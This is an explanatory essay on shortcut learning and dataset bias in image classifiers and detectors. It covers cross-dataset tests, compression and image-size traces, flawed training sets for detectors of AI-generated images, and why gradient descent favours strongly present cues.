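# Can a model trained on one kind of data understand what it detects?

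## The question and the terms it needs

Image recognition is the part of machine learning that deals with naming what a picture shows. Engineers gather pictures, label them with the right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts a program (the model) until its answers match, rather than writing rules for what, say, a cow looks like. A *collection*, or dataset, is a set of images or texts gathered in one way and used to train or test a model. Every collection has peculiarities, such as the places its photographers favoured or the scanner a hospital owned. A model can use these regularities as readily as the object's appearance. Researchers therefore disagree about what a high test score shows, and about whether a model trained on one collection can understand the things it names.

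### Training and scoring

A *classifier* takes a whole image and returns one label from a fixed list. It uses a neural network to turn the pixels into successive lists of numbers. The numbers that encode the image before the final decision are its *representation*, and a last step converts them into a score for each label. Training by *gradient descent* starts with more or less arbitrary network settings. For each batch of images, it measures how far the scores are from the right labels (the *loss*), calculates which direction to change each setting to reduce the loss, and adjusts the settings slightly. The loss depends only on the network's answers, so any method of reaching the right labels can lower it.

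Researchers score the classifier by keeping part of the collection out of training and counting its correct answers on that part. This is the *held-out test*. They usually split the collection at random, so both parts have the same mix of animals, places and cameras.

An *object detector* also has to locate the objects it labels. People draw boxes around the objects in the training images, and the loss penalises misplaced boxes as well as wrong labels. In scoring, a predicted box typically counts as a hit if its label is right and its overlap with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold finds more objects but raises more false alarms, and the usual score, average precision, summarises that trade-off. A correct box doesn't prove that the detector used the object, because the network can use pixels outside the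 box to label its contents.

### Resemblance or recognition

In its strongest form, the worry is that a model trained on one collection of images has a misleading picture of the world, and that its successes may show only that the new images resemble the training images.

There is a mathematical version. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that as the steps of gradient descent become vanishingly small, the trained network's output *y* for a new image *x* approaches

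*y* = Σ *aᵢ* K(*x*, *xᵢ*) + *b*

The *xᵢ* are the training examples, K measures the similarity between the new image and each of them, the *aᵢ* are weights, and *b* is the network's output before training. The prediction is a weighted comparison with the training set. Domingos concluded that this casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data.

The theorem is weaker evidence against understanding than it first appears. Domingos noted that the weights and *b* change with the new image, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine (a method that stores examples and compares new cases with them), and that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond small steps. More importantly, K adds up, over the whole course of training, how similarly the network's outputs for two images respond to changes in its settings. Images that differ in almost every pixel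 can be close by that measure. A network that had picked out the shape of a cow could treat a cow on a beach and a cow in a barn as similar, and the theorem would still hold. The question is then which properties of an image make K large.

The other possibility is that the model learned to recognize the object itself. Even if most of the cows in the training images stand on grass, the model may have learned features that cows share and that let it recognize a cow in other settings.

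In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the resemblance account directly. CLIP is a *vision-language model*. Such models are trained on images and text together and can match the two, as CLIP does, or answer questions about images. On a test made of sketches, a version trained on web images was right 35% of the time when its training set held nothing similar and up to 69% of the time when it held a near-duplicate, which supports the worry. The researchers then deleted the 8.3 million training images that were closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected about 14% from a model trained on ImageNet with the same score on ordinary photographs.

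Near copies, then, explain little of CLIP's success. But the training set still contained many other sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reported that CLIP models trained only on natural images, without drawings or other renditions, were considerably less accurate on renditions at every scale. CLIP needs to have seen sketches, but apparently not ones very similar to those in the test.

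### Cows on grass, camels on sand

A small example makes the two possibilities easier to tell apart. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagined a network that learns to separate cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The network calls green landscapes cows and beige ones camels, and it fails on cows at the beach. (They had in mind an actual study, by Beery and colleagues, of camera-trap photographs of animals in unfamiliar places.)

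Suppose the collection holds 500 cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A *cue* is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. The hump is an *object cue* because it is part of the animal. The ground is a cue only because cows in this collection usually stand on grass and camels on sand.

Now take a rule that reads only the ground and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. It is right on 950 of the 1,000 photographs, and on held-out photographs with the same proportions it scores 95%. If ground and animal are independent, half of each species stands on the wrong ground and the score is 50%, no better than a coin. If every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, it scores 0%. Compare a rule that reads only the animal and, being imperfect, errs one time in ten wherever the animal stands:

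| Test photographs | Rule that reads the ground | Rule that reads the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out, same proportions | 95% | 90% |
| Ground and animal independent | 50% | 90% |
| Ground and animal swapped | 0% | 90% |

The held-out test ranks the worse of the two rules higher. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, like the difference between the first row and the others. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training collection but fails when an accompanying cue changes.

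How badly a shortcut fails depends on the test set. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes this in a model with one dependable input and one shortcut input. Under noise, training switches the model to the shortcut once the shortcut's average correlation with the label passes a threshold. The resulting model does worse than the dependable rule on any test set where the correlation is below that threshold, and worse than guessing where it is negative. In the cow example, the model does worse than the dependable rule when fewer than 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground, and worse than guessing when fewer than 50% do.

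Real networks rarely follow either rule exactly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land, with the rest on the opposite background. A standard network fitted the training images perfectly and scored 97.3% on the test, weighted to the training proportions, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A rule that used only the background would have got every mismatched bird wrong, so the network had learned something about birds, but not enough to classify the mismatched ones reliably. These errors barely lower the average because mismatches are rare, with only 56 of the 4,795 training images showing a waterbird on land.

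Models make similar mistakes on ordinary photographs. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) shows a model labeling a picture "ski" when it contains a ski mask and the Alps but no skis. The paper attributes up to 15% of the errors that state-of-the-art models of the time made on artifacts to such co-occurrences.

### Which rule did training find?

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning" and sorts decision rules into nested levels. The widest level contains every possible rule, most of them useless. Some of these rules fit the training set. Some of those also pass the held-out test, while the others work only on the training examples (overfitting). Among the rules that pass the held-out test, one is the *intended rule*, which keeps working when the data change,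 and the rest are shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network learned the task and did well on held-out images, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and location. At least three rules would pass the held-out test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Moving the shapes reveals whether a network relies on location, and varying their size reveals whether it relies on the number of white pixels. Testing on more images from the same collection would reveal neither. The choice of network also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters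 across the whole image, could not have used the location rule.

The cow example departs slightly from this scheme, because the ground rule gets 50 of the 1,000 photographs wrong. But a large network can use the ground rule and memorise the 50 exceptions, which gives it 100% accuracy in training and still about 95% on held-out photographs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes such memorising as one reason very large models are especially prone to shortcuts. The ambiguity also arises in real applications. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found, in fields from medical imaging to genomics, that one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use.

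Geirhos and colleagues admit that which rule counts as "intended" depends on who is judging. For someone sorting birds by habitat, the background would be the right thing to use. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. The word "spurious" is also used inconsistently. Statisticians use it for a correlation without a causal link, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 65 papers and found very few that relied on causal definitions. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held on new data, matched what a human would use, or did social harm.

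For this question, the most useful definition of a *spurious correlation* is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the dataset but not in new data generally. The link may come from careless collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, or from a real pattern in the world, such as cows spending their time on grass. Using such a link is not always a fault, since people use context too. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark with controlled backgrounds, treats it as a fault when the background alone triggers a label for an object that isn't in the image.

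### A working test

Philosophers have their own accounts of what understanding requires, but a simpler test is enough for most of the evidence. A model's answer should change when the object changes and stay the same when anything else does. If the cow moves from the meadow to the beach, the answer should still be "cow", and if a camel replaces it in the meadow, the answer should change. Researchers can look for such pictures or make them. A *counterfactual image* is one altered in a single respect, such as a dog given a fifth leg, to test whether the answer changes to match.

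*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that act on spoken or written instructions. Its ordinary tests keep the pairings of task and visual cue from training, and its harder tests pair each task with a cue from a different task. It then counts how often the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training, which is a better measure than the failure rate alone. If the cow collection also included horses, labelling a cow on sand "horse" would show only that the model was wrong, while labelling it "camel" would suggest that it was relying on the sand.

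A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint, and they advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. That is a sensible starting point, but it can't settle the question, because a sceptic can always propose another cue that nobody has varied. Each time researchers vary a cue and the answer stays the same, fewer shortcuts remain that could explain the result.

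### Three senses of "one kind of data"

The claim that a model has seen only one kind of data can mean any of three things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

"One kind of data" may mean a single collection. A collection can still be quite mixed. The NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that shuffling discards information about which properties stay stable from writer to writer. The properties that the collection as a whole still shares are its *dataset signature*, by which images can be traced to the collection they came from. The natural check is a *cross-dataset test*, which uses examples of the same object from a different collection.

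They may also mean data from one source, such as a single hospital or camera. This is narrower, and the source can leave marks that no viewer would notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for such marks with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a representation to find out what information it contains. Their probes could recover details of file compression and of the camera from the representations of standard image networks far more often than chance. Such details can predict content, because people photograph different things in different ways. For example, web images with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. If all the training images come from one camera, its mark is the same on every image and cannot help to separate the labels, but the model has also had no chance to learn to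 ignore it.

The last sense of "one kind of data" is a single medium, only text or only images. A text model may be trained on thousands of statements about cows but no pictures of them, while an image model may be trained on thousands of pictures of cows but no information about milk. The objection here is that a single medium can carry only some kinds of knowledge, so a more varied set of photographs would not answer it. Adding a second medium does not remove the problem of spurious patterns, either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions built around 124 such patterns and found that even the best models of that year often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with unseen patterns but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

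## How a dataset leaves its own mark on the images

People who work with image collections can often tell which one a picture comes from. Torralba and Efros tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) with a game called "Name That Dataset", and most people in their laboratories got more than 75% right. They then trained a classifier to do the same task, using 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections and reducing each image to simple measurements, such as a tiny thumbnail or counts of edge directions. The best version identified the correct collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as the training set grew.

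Some of this success is unsurprising, because one of the twelve collections showed household objects on a black background and others showed whole landscapes. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only cars from five collections, cropped to the boxes that people had drawn around them. The classifier still identified the right collection for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden behind small objects.

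### Four sources of bias

Torralba and Efros traced these differences to four sources, including selection bias and capture bias. *Selection bias* comes from how the pictures are chosen. A collection built from keyword searches, for example, contains whatever search engines return for the keyword. *Capture bias* comes from the habits of photographers, who usually put the object in the middle of the frame. When the two researchers searched the web for "mug", almost all the mugs had their handles on the right.

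*Label bias* arises because people draw category boundaries differently. One labeller calls "grass" what another calls "lawn". A model that has perfectly learned one collection's labelling conventions will therefore score lower on another, even if it correctly identifies what is in the picture.

*Negative set bias* concerns the pictures that don't contain the object. To learn what a boat is, a classifier also needs pictures without boats. Nearly every picture of a boat shows water, so if the pictures without boats show offices and streets, the classifier can tell the two groups apart as well by detecting water as by detecting boats. A collection therefore needs many pictures of empty rivers and lakes, so that relying on water fails during training.

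To measure this last bias, the researchers trained a car detector on each of six collections. They tested each detector on cars from its own collection, first mixed with non-cars from that collection and then with non-cars from all six. In the second test, average precision fell by 20% for SUN09, a collection of scenes (from 67.6 to 53.8), by 18% for LabelMe and by 16% for PASCAL VOC. The cars were the same in both tests, so these detectors must have been mistaking unfamiliar objects for cars. The ImageNet detector did not get worse, which the researchers attributed to the variety of its negative examples.

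### What a classifier loses on other collections

The same paper contains an early large cross-dataset test. For each of the six collections, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to find images containing a car, using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without, and then tested it on all six. Average precision was 53.4 when a classifier was tested on the collection it was trained on and 27.5 on the others. Every collection counts equally in both averages, so harder test sets can't explain the drop.

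The size of the drop varied widely. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 had the highest score on its own dataset and the largest drop, falling 73%, from 96.9 to 26.7, on other datasets. The one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. On the PASCAL test, the ImageNet classifier scored slightly higher than the one trained on PASCAL (36.0 against 35.2).

The researchers also worked out what a training image is worth on a foreign test. Let APᵢⱼ(*n*) be the average precision on collection *j* of a detector trained on *n* examples from collection *i*. The value α of an example from *i* is then the number for which

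APⱼⱼ(*n*) = APᵢⱼ(*n*/α)

On the PASCAL test, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car as a training example, so it took about four LabelMe cars to match one from PASCAL. Because accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, the researchers estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples. In their table, no example from another dataset was worth as much as one from the dataset being tested.

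These classifiers used hand-designed measurements, and each test contained only 50 pictures with cars, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current networks. Accuracy can fall on another collection because the model relied on a shortcut, or because its training images had a gap. The researchers remarked that no reasonable algorithm that has seen only racing cars from behind will recognise a family sedan from the side. A model trained on such images may have detected cars by their own features but been trained on too few kinds of car.

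### Larger collections, easier guessing

Over the next decade, collections grew much larger, and their makers tried to make them more varied. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with YFCC, CC and DataComp. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while the other two contain captioned images from the wider web. They trained a modern network on a million images from each collection. It named the correct collection for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then tried all 20 combinations of three collections out of six, and the network scored above 80% on 16 of them.

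People found the task hard. Twenty volunteers, all machine-learning researchers, sorted 100 images each and could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. They averaged 45.4% accuracy, and those with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. Yet a network with 7,000 adjustable settings, compared with 27 million in the standard one, reached 72.4%.

Liu and He tested whether the networks had memorised their training images by drawing three false "collections" at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which image belonged to which set if the sets were small, but it scored only about 33% on new images, which is chance. With the real collections, training on more images improved scores on new ones, so the collections must differ in ways that carry over beyond the training images.

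Those differences still matter for models trained to do something else. The collections share no labels, so the researchers could not repeat the car test. Instead, they trained a network on each collection to match altered copies of the same image, which requires no labels, and measured each network's loss on all six collections. On every collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. The network trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76 on YFCC and 2.76 on LAION, another web collection. The network trained on DataComp did almost as well on LAION as the network trained on LAION (1.80 against 1.78). DataComp and LAION draw on the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl.

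Liu and He suspected that the networks were using traces of file compression or colour processing to name the collection, so they distorted both the training and the test images to try to destroy those traces. Accuracy was 78.1% after heavy blurring, 75.1% after strong random noise, and 68.4% when they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the networks must be using more than such traces. They also found that the network trained to name the three collections had learned something about objects. A probe on its representation assigned 27.7% of ImageNet photographs to the correct category out of 1,000, compared with 6.7% for a network with random settings. What it had learned was limited, since standard training without labels gives 68% or more.

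### Content or image size?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, offered a different explanation. They noticed that the three collections contain images of different sizes. A network takes input of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks large pictures and enlarges small ones. Shrinking discards detail, enlarging fills the gaps with blended pixels, and both leave faint regular patterns. A network that can detect these patterns can infer an image's original size and use it to guess the collection. They argued that blurring and adding noise do not reliably remove the patterns. A tiny network could learn to detect them, though a person would hardly notice them.

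In their first experiment, they trained three networks to identify which collection an image came from. They then gave the networks 1,000 computer-generated textures that contained no objects and measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of these to DataComp. With textures of 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Image size was clearly influencing the answers, but the effect was much weaker for the larger textures, nearly half of which the networks assigned to the other two collections.

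In the second experiment, the researchers shrank all images to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged them to 224, so that every image went through the same last step. The networks' accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Shrinking the images also removes real detail, which could explain part of the drop, and the networks were still right about twice as often as chance.

For the third, Saleknia and Sabokrou isolated what resizing changes by shrinking each image to 224 by 224, enlarging it back to its original size, and subtracting the original. Networks trained only on these *residual images* scored 88.5% to 89.4%, better than networks trained on the photographs. Resizing damages an image most where brightness changes abruptly, at the edges of things, so a residual image is also a rough line drawing of the scene. The network could use the drawing as well as the traces of resizing, so Saleknia and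 Sabokrou go too far when they treat the residuals as pure traces.

To measure differences in content alone, they used a method that never tells the computer which collection an image came from. They ran the images through DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the resulting representations into three groups by similarity. They then matched the groups to the collections in the way that gave the highest accuracy, which was 46.95%, against 33.3% by chance. The same procedure recovered the ten object categories of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, with 81.8% accuracy. They concluded that the differences in content are small and that the high separability reported earlier largely disappears.

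Their own results make that conclusion doubtful. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add the numbers in a representation, identified the collection 66.91% of the time from the same DINOv2 representations, so they contained information that clustering missed. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that the probe is picking up leftover traces of image size, and they have evidence that it can. They enlarged DataComp images with software that adds plausible detail, then tested whether each method could separate the enlarged copies from the originals, which show the same things. The probe was right 76.61% of the time and clustering 50.01%, where guessing gives 50%. The probe's 66.91% therefore can't be taken as a measure of content alone.

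Clustering is also an imperfect measure of content, because the most obvious grouping of the images may not be the one that separates the collections. Suppose one collection shows cows and camels on grass and another shows cows and camels on sand. An algorithm that sorts the pictures into two groups may well sort them by animal, and it would then identify the right collection only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the ground, which is part of the content, identifies the collection every time. Saleknia and Sabokrou define a difference in content by how well the best possible classifier could identify the collection from content alone, and clustering can fall far short of that classifier's accuracy.

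A better test is to remove the pixels and keep a description of what they show. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had done this for the same three collections. They converted every image into simpler forms and trained a new classifier on each form:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy at naming the collection (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| The original images | 82.0% |
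| Images compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map giving the type of thing at each point | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| One sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| The presence or absence of each ImageNet object | 52.0% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

The strongest evidence comes from the captions. A classifier that read only a one-sentence caption of each image, with no access to its resolution, was right nearly twice as often as chance. A little information about image quality might still have leaked through, since the captions came from a vision-language model that saw the pixels and could have described a small picture as blurry, but this is unlikely to account for much of the result. The topics also differ visibly. YFCC is full of outdoor scenes and people doing things together, while DataComp has many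 products on plain backgrounds. Saleknia and Sabokrou found similar themes in the images that their clustering had placed correctly.

Both camps are partly right. Content alone identifies the collection for about two images in three, and image size helps networks raise that to 85%. Nobody can say exactly how much each cue contributes, because the cues overlap. For example, if product pictures also tend to be small, their size and subject point to the same collection.

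### When the mark becomes a shortcut

A model can use a dataset's mark as a shortcut only if the mark varies from image to image and correlates with the labels. Stojnić and colleagues had used probes to recover compression and camera details from standard networks. They also investigated whether such correlations occur and whether they explain why networks encode these details.

The researchers first checked whether JPEG settings were related to object categories in existing collections. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, makes files smaller by discarding fine detail, and its settings determine how much detail is lost and how coarsely the file stores colour. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. It was 0.047 in the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000.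 Although both values are small, networks trained on the larger version consistently encoded more about compression, and compression affected their answers more. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two versions also differ in size and content.

The researchers then created the link on purpose. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 categories. They recompressed the training images without changing what the pictures showed. Each image received its category's settings with a chosen probability, and random settings otherwise. At a probability of 0%, the compression gave no information about the object, and at 100%, every category had its own fixed settings.

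As the link between compression and category grew stronger, the networks encoded more about compression and became worse at recognising objects in the original test images. They became better at recognising objects in test images recompressed in the same way as the training images, so a held-out test with the same link would have shown an improvement and hidden the damage. These networks also encoded more about how much an image had been resized and which company had made the camera, although the researchers had not linked either of these to the categories. The networks seem to have become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

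To measure how much compression influences the answers, Stojnić and colleagues used a simple recogniser that labels a test image according to the labelled images with the most similar representations. In one condition, only the images of the right category shared the test image's compression. In the other, only the images of the wrong categories did. A network that ignored compression would score the same in both. The gap between the two scores, which they call distraction, widened as the link in the training data grew stronger.

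Camera settings behaved similarly. About 40 million images in a large web collection still had a record of their camera settings, and the researchers sorted the images' captions into 6,238 topics. They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weakened, natural or strengthened (Cramér's V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396), and trained networks on each set to match images with captions. The type of camera consistently interfered more with the networks' results when the link was strengthened, and tended to interfere less when it was weakened. The networks trained with the weakened link were also the best at recognising objects. It was less clear whether a stronger link also made the networks encode more about the camera.

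### Weakening the dependence

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, with no artificial link. The first randomly alters the training images by shifting their colours, blurring them or turning them grey, so that fine pixel patterns become a less reliable guide to the label.

The second remedy corrects a trained network by adding one layer that transforms its representation. A small classifier first learns to predict the JPEG settings from the transformed representation, and the added layer then learns to reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance. The layer must also keep each representation close to the original, because otherwise it could achieve this by erasing all the information. These steps are repeated ten times.

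The table gives the accuracy at recognising objects and the distraction caused by each kind of trace, in percentage points:

| Network | Object accuracy | Compression | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Both remedies work, and they work better together. The added layer was trained only against JPEG settings, but it also reduced distraction by resizing and camera type, which fits the earlier finding that sensitivity to one trace brings sensitivity to others. The paper presents this as involving no loss in recognition, but its table shows a small loss of 1.7 points when the two remedies are combined. The remaining distraction is also small, and even the standard network lost only a few points to distraction.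 In ordinary photographs, these traces usually influence the answer without deciding it.

The altered training images also improved accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches, from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings and other renditions of objects, and from 44.2% to 45.0% on artificially damaged photographs. The researchers attribute this to ignoring pixel traces. That may explain part of the gain, but training on grey and blurred photographs also gives a network practice in doing without colour and fine texture, which sketches lack. The added layer gives clearer evidence because it was trained only against JPEG settings. It improved many networks on the same kinds of picture, especially the networks that had been most sensitive, but sometimes made less sensitive networks slightly worse.

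### Detectors that learned the file format

The link between mark and label is strongest when the images for each label come from a separate collection. Researchers usually build training sets for detectors of AI-generated images this way, taking real photographs from an existing collection and adding pictures from an image generator. A detector can then label every image in the set correctly just by recognizing which collection it came from. The same can happen in medicine when sick and healthy patients come from different places, since networks can identify the hospital that took an X-ray.

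Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined six such training sets. In nearly all of them, the real photographs were JPEG files, while the generated images were PNG files, a format that discards no image data. The makers of one set had saved the photographs as PNG too, but most had already been compressed as JPEGs, which leaves traces in the pixels. The researchers also studied GenImage, one of the largest sets, which pairs ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. When they compressed the generated pictures even lightly, detectors trained on GenImage began to classify them as real.

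That result alone does not prove that the detectors were responding to compression, because compressing a generated picture might also destroy the faint generator traces that a detector ought to find. So the researchers used real photographs of faces that had never been compressed, which had no generator traces to destroy. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.45% of them as real, rising to 94.84% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. The faces were the same in every version, so the compression itself must have moved the detector's answers towards "real".

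Image size gave the detectors a second clue. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one size, while the real photographs vary in size. The detector trained on BigGAN, whose pictures are 128 by 128 pixels, correctly classified most real photographs but tended to misclassify very small ones. The detector trained on Midjourney, whose pictures are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, did worse on large photographs. Grommelt and colleagues trained these detectors on equally compressed images, because differences in compression would otherwise have hidden the effect of size.

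Finally, they removed both clues. They selected photographs with the same level of JPEG compression and sizes close to those of the generator's images, compressed the generated images to match, and balanced the subjects. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Even so, average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. The networks learned more about generated images because they could no longer rely on compression or size to identify them.

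Scores fell slightly, however, on pictures of the same size as the generated ones in training. For example, detectors trained on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion had done very well on pictures from another generator, Wukong, but did about seven points worse after the correction. Both generators produce pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, so the detectors had recognised Wukong's pictures partly by their size.

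Later tests of detectors have accounted for this problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reported results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs. According to the paper, the difference did not affect its own method, which learns a model of real images and looks for pictures that do not fit it, but some leading detectors performed less consistently. Testing on uncompressed photographs is a sensible check on any detector because both the real and the generated images then lack JPEG traces.

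A model that recognises cows has no use for fine pixel patterns, but they may be the only cue available to a detector of generated images, so making detectors ignore them altogether cannot be the solution. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks they had made most sensitive to compression were noticeably better at separating generated images from real ones than the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, which averaged only 57.3%. Using these patterns is complicated, however, because generators seem to copy them from their own training photographs. When the researchers trained networks entirely on Stable Diffusion pictures, all compressed in the same way, the networks still became sensitive to compression and resizing.

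Matching compression and size also leaves other differences in place. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, whereas the real photographs in GenImage come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to distinguish the styles of the two datasets. Liu and He trained a network on images from YFCC, LAION and ImageNet, and it identified which dataset an image came from 91.9% of the time. Grommelt and colleagues therefore recommend training a detector on the same real photographs that the generator learned from, with nearly equal distributions of compression and size for real and generated images.

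## Why training settles on the easiest cue, and why one dataset cannot reveal it

The detectors trained on GenImage relied on compression and image size even though the generated images also contained traces of their generators. This is partly because gradient descent gives a cue more weight the more strongly it appears in the input.

### Two cues of unequal strength

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers that gradient descent can train. It multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results into a score, and converts the score into a probability. Suppose each photograph comes down to two numbers, *x₁* for the ground and *x₂* for the animal, and let the label *y* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Both cues predict the label perfectly, but the ground fills most of the picture and its number is ten times as large:

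*x₁* = 10*y* and *x₂* = *y*

The score is *s* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*, and the loss on one image is log(1 + e^(−*ys*)). Both weights start at zero. If *p* is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label and η is the step size, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δ*w₁* = 10η*p* and Δ*w₂* = η*p*

The weight on the ground is therefore ten times the weight on the animal after every step. The ground's number is also ten times as large, so its contribution to the score is 100 times the animal's. For a cow on sand, the ground contributes −100*w₂* and the animal +*w₂*, so the model answers "camel" no matter how long it has trained.

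The animal's weight also stays small. Suppose training stops when the model assigns 99% probability to the correct label for every training image, which requires a score of about 4.6. With both cues present, *w₂* is then only 0.045, compared with 4.6 if the animal were the only cue. Given a cow on a blank background, where *x₁* is zero, the model still labels it "cow", but with a probability of only 51%.

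Using another loss function that depends only on the model's score would not change these ratios, because every training image pushes the weights in the same direction, moving the ground weight ten times as far as the animal weight. Only images in which the two cues conflict can push the weights in a different direction.

When the ground predicts the correct label in only a fraction α of the images, the ground's weight initially grows in proportion to its strength times (2α − 1). At α = 0.95, that factor is 0.9, so the ground needs to be only about 11% stronger than the animal for its weight to grow faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) trained a linear model on artificial data and found that its behaviour switched at this threshold.

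### Availability and predictivity

A stronger cue's head start in training need not last. If both cues are sometimes wrong, a linear model's loss is lowest at finite weights, and making a cue ten times as large only makes its best weight ten times smaller. With enough training, the cue's strength therefore stops mattering. Consistent with this, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that linear models had almost no bias towards strong cues, but that networks with even one hidden layer (an intermediate list of numbers between input and answer) did have this bias.

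They separated two properties of a cue. *Predictivity* is how often the cue indicates the right label, and *availability* is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right no more often than that. They mixed both into a list of 100 numbers and amplified the shortcut by varying amounts. Because the shortcut carried some real information, which justified relying on it a little, they measured how much more a network relied on it than the statistically best classifier would.

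When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that cue was amplified enough, they relied on it more even if it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in networks with more layers. It also appeared in images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one of the cues. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive.

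Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the cue's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04, so the second needs only about 24% more amplification to overtake the first. The derivation assumes little noise and replaces the network's exact formula with an approximation, and the difference in sensitivity only appears in a ninth derivative, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

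They then used Sagawa and colleagues' images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water and land backgrounds, keeping the bird itself 99% predictive of the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than the best classifier's would have. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the birds or removed patches or colour from the background. This is useful evidence because these changes made the background harder to use without adding more varied birds.

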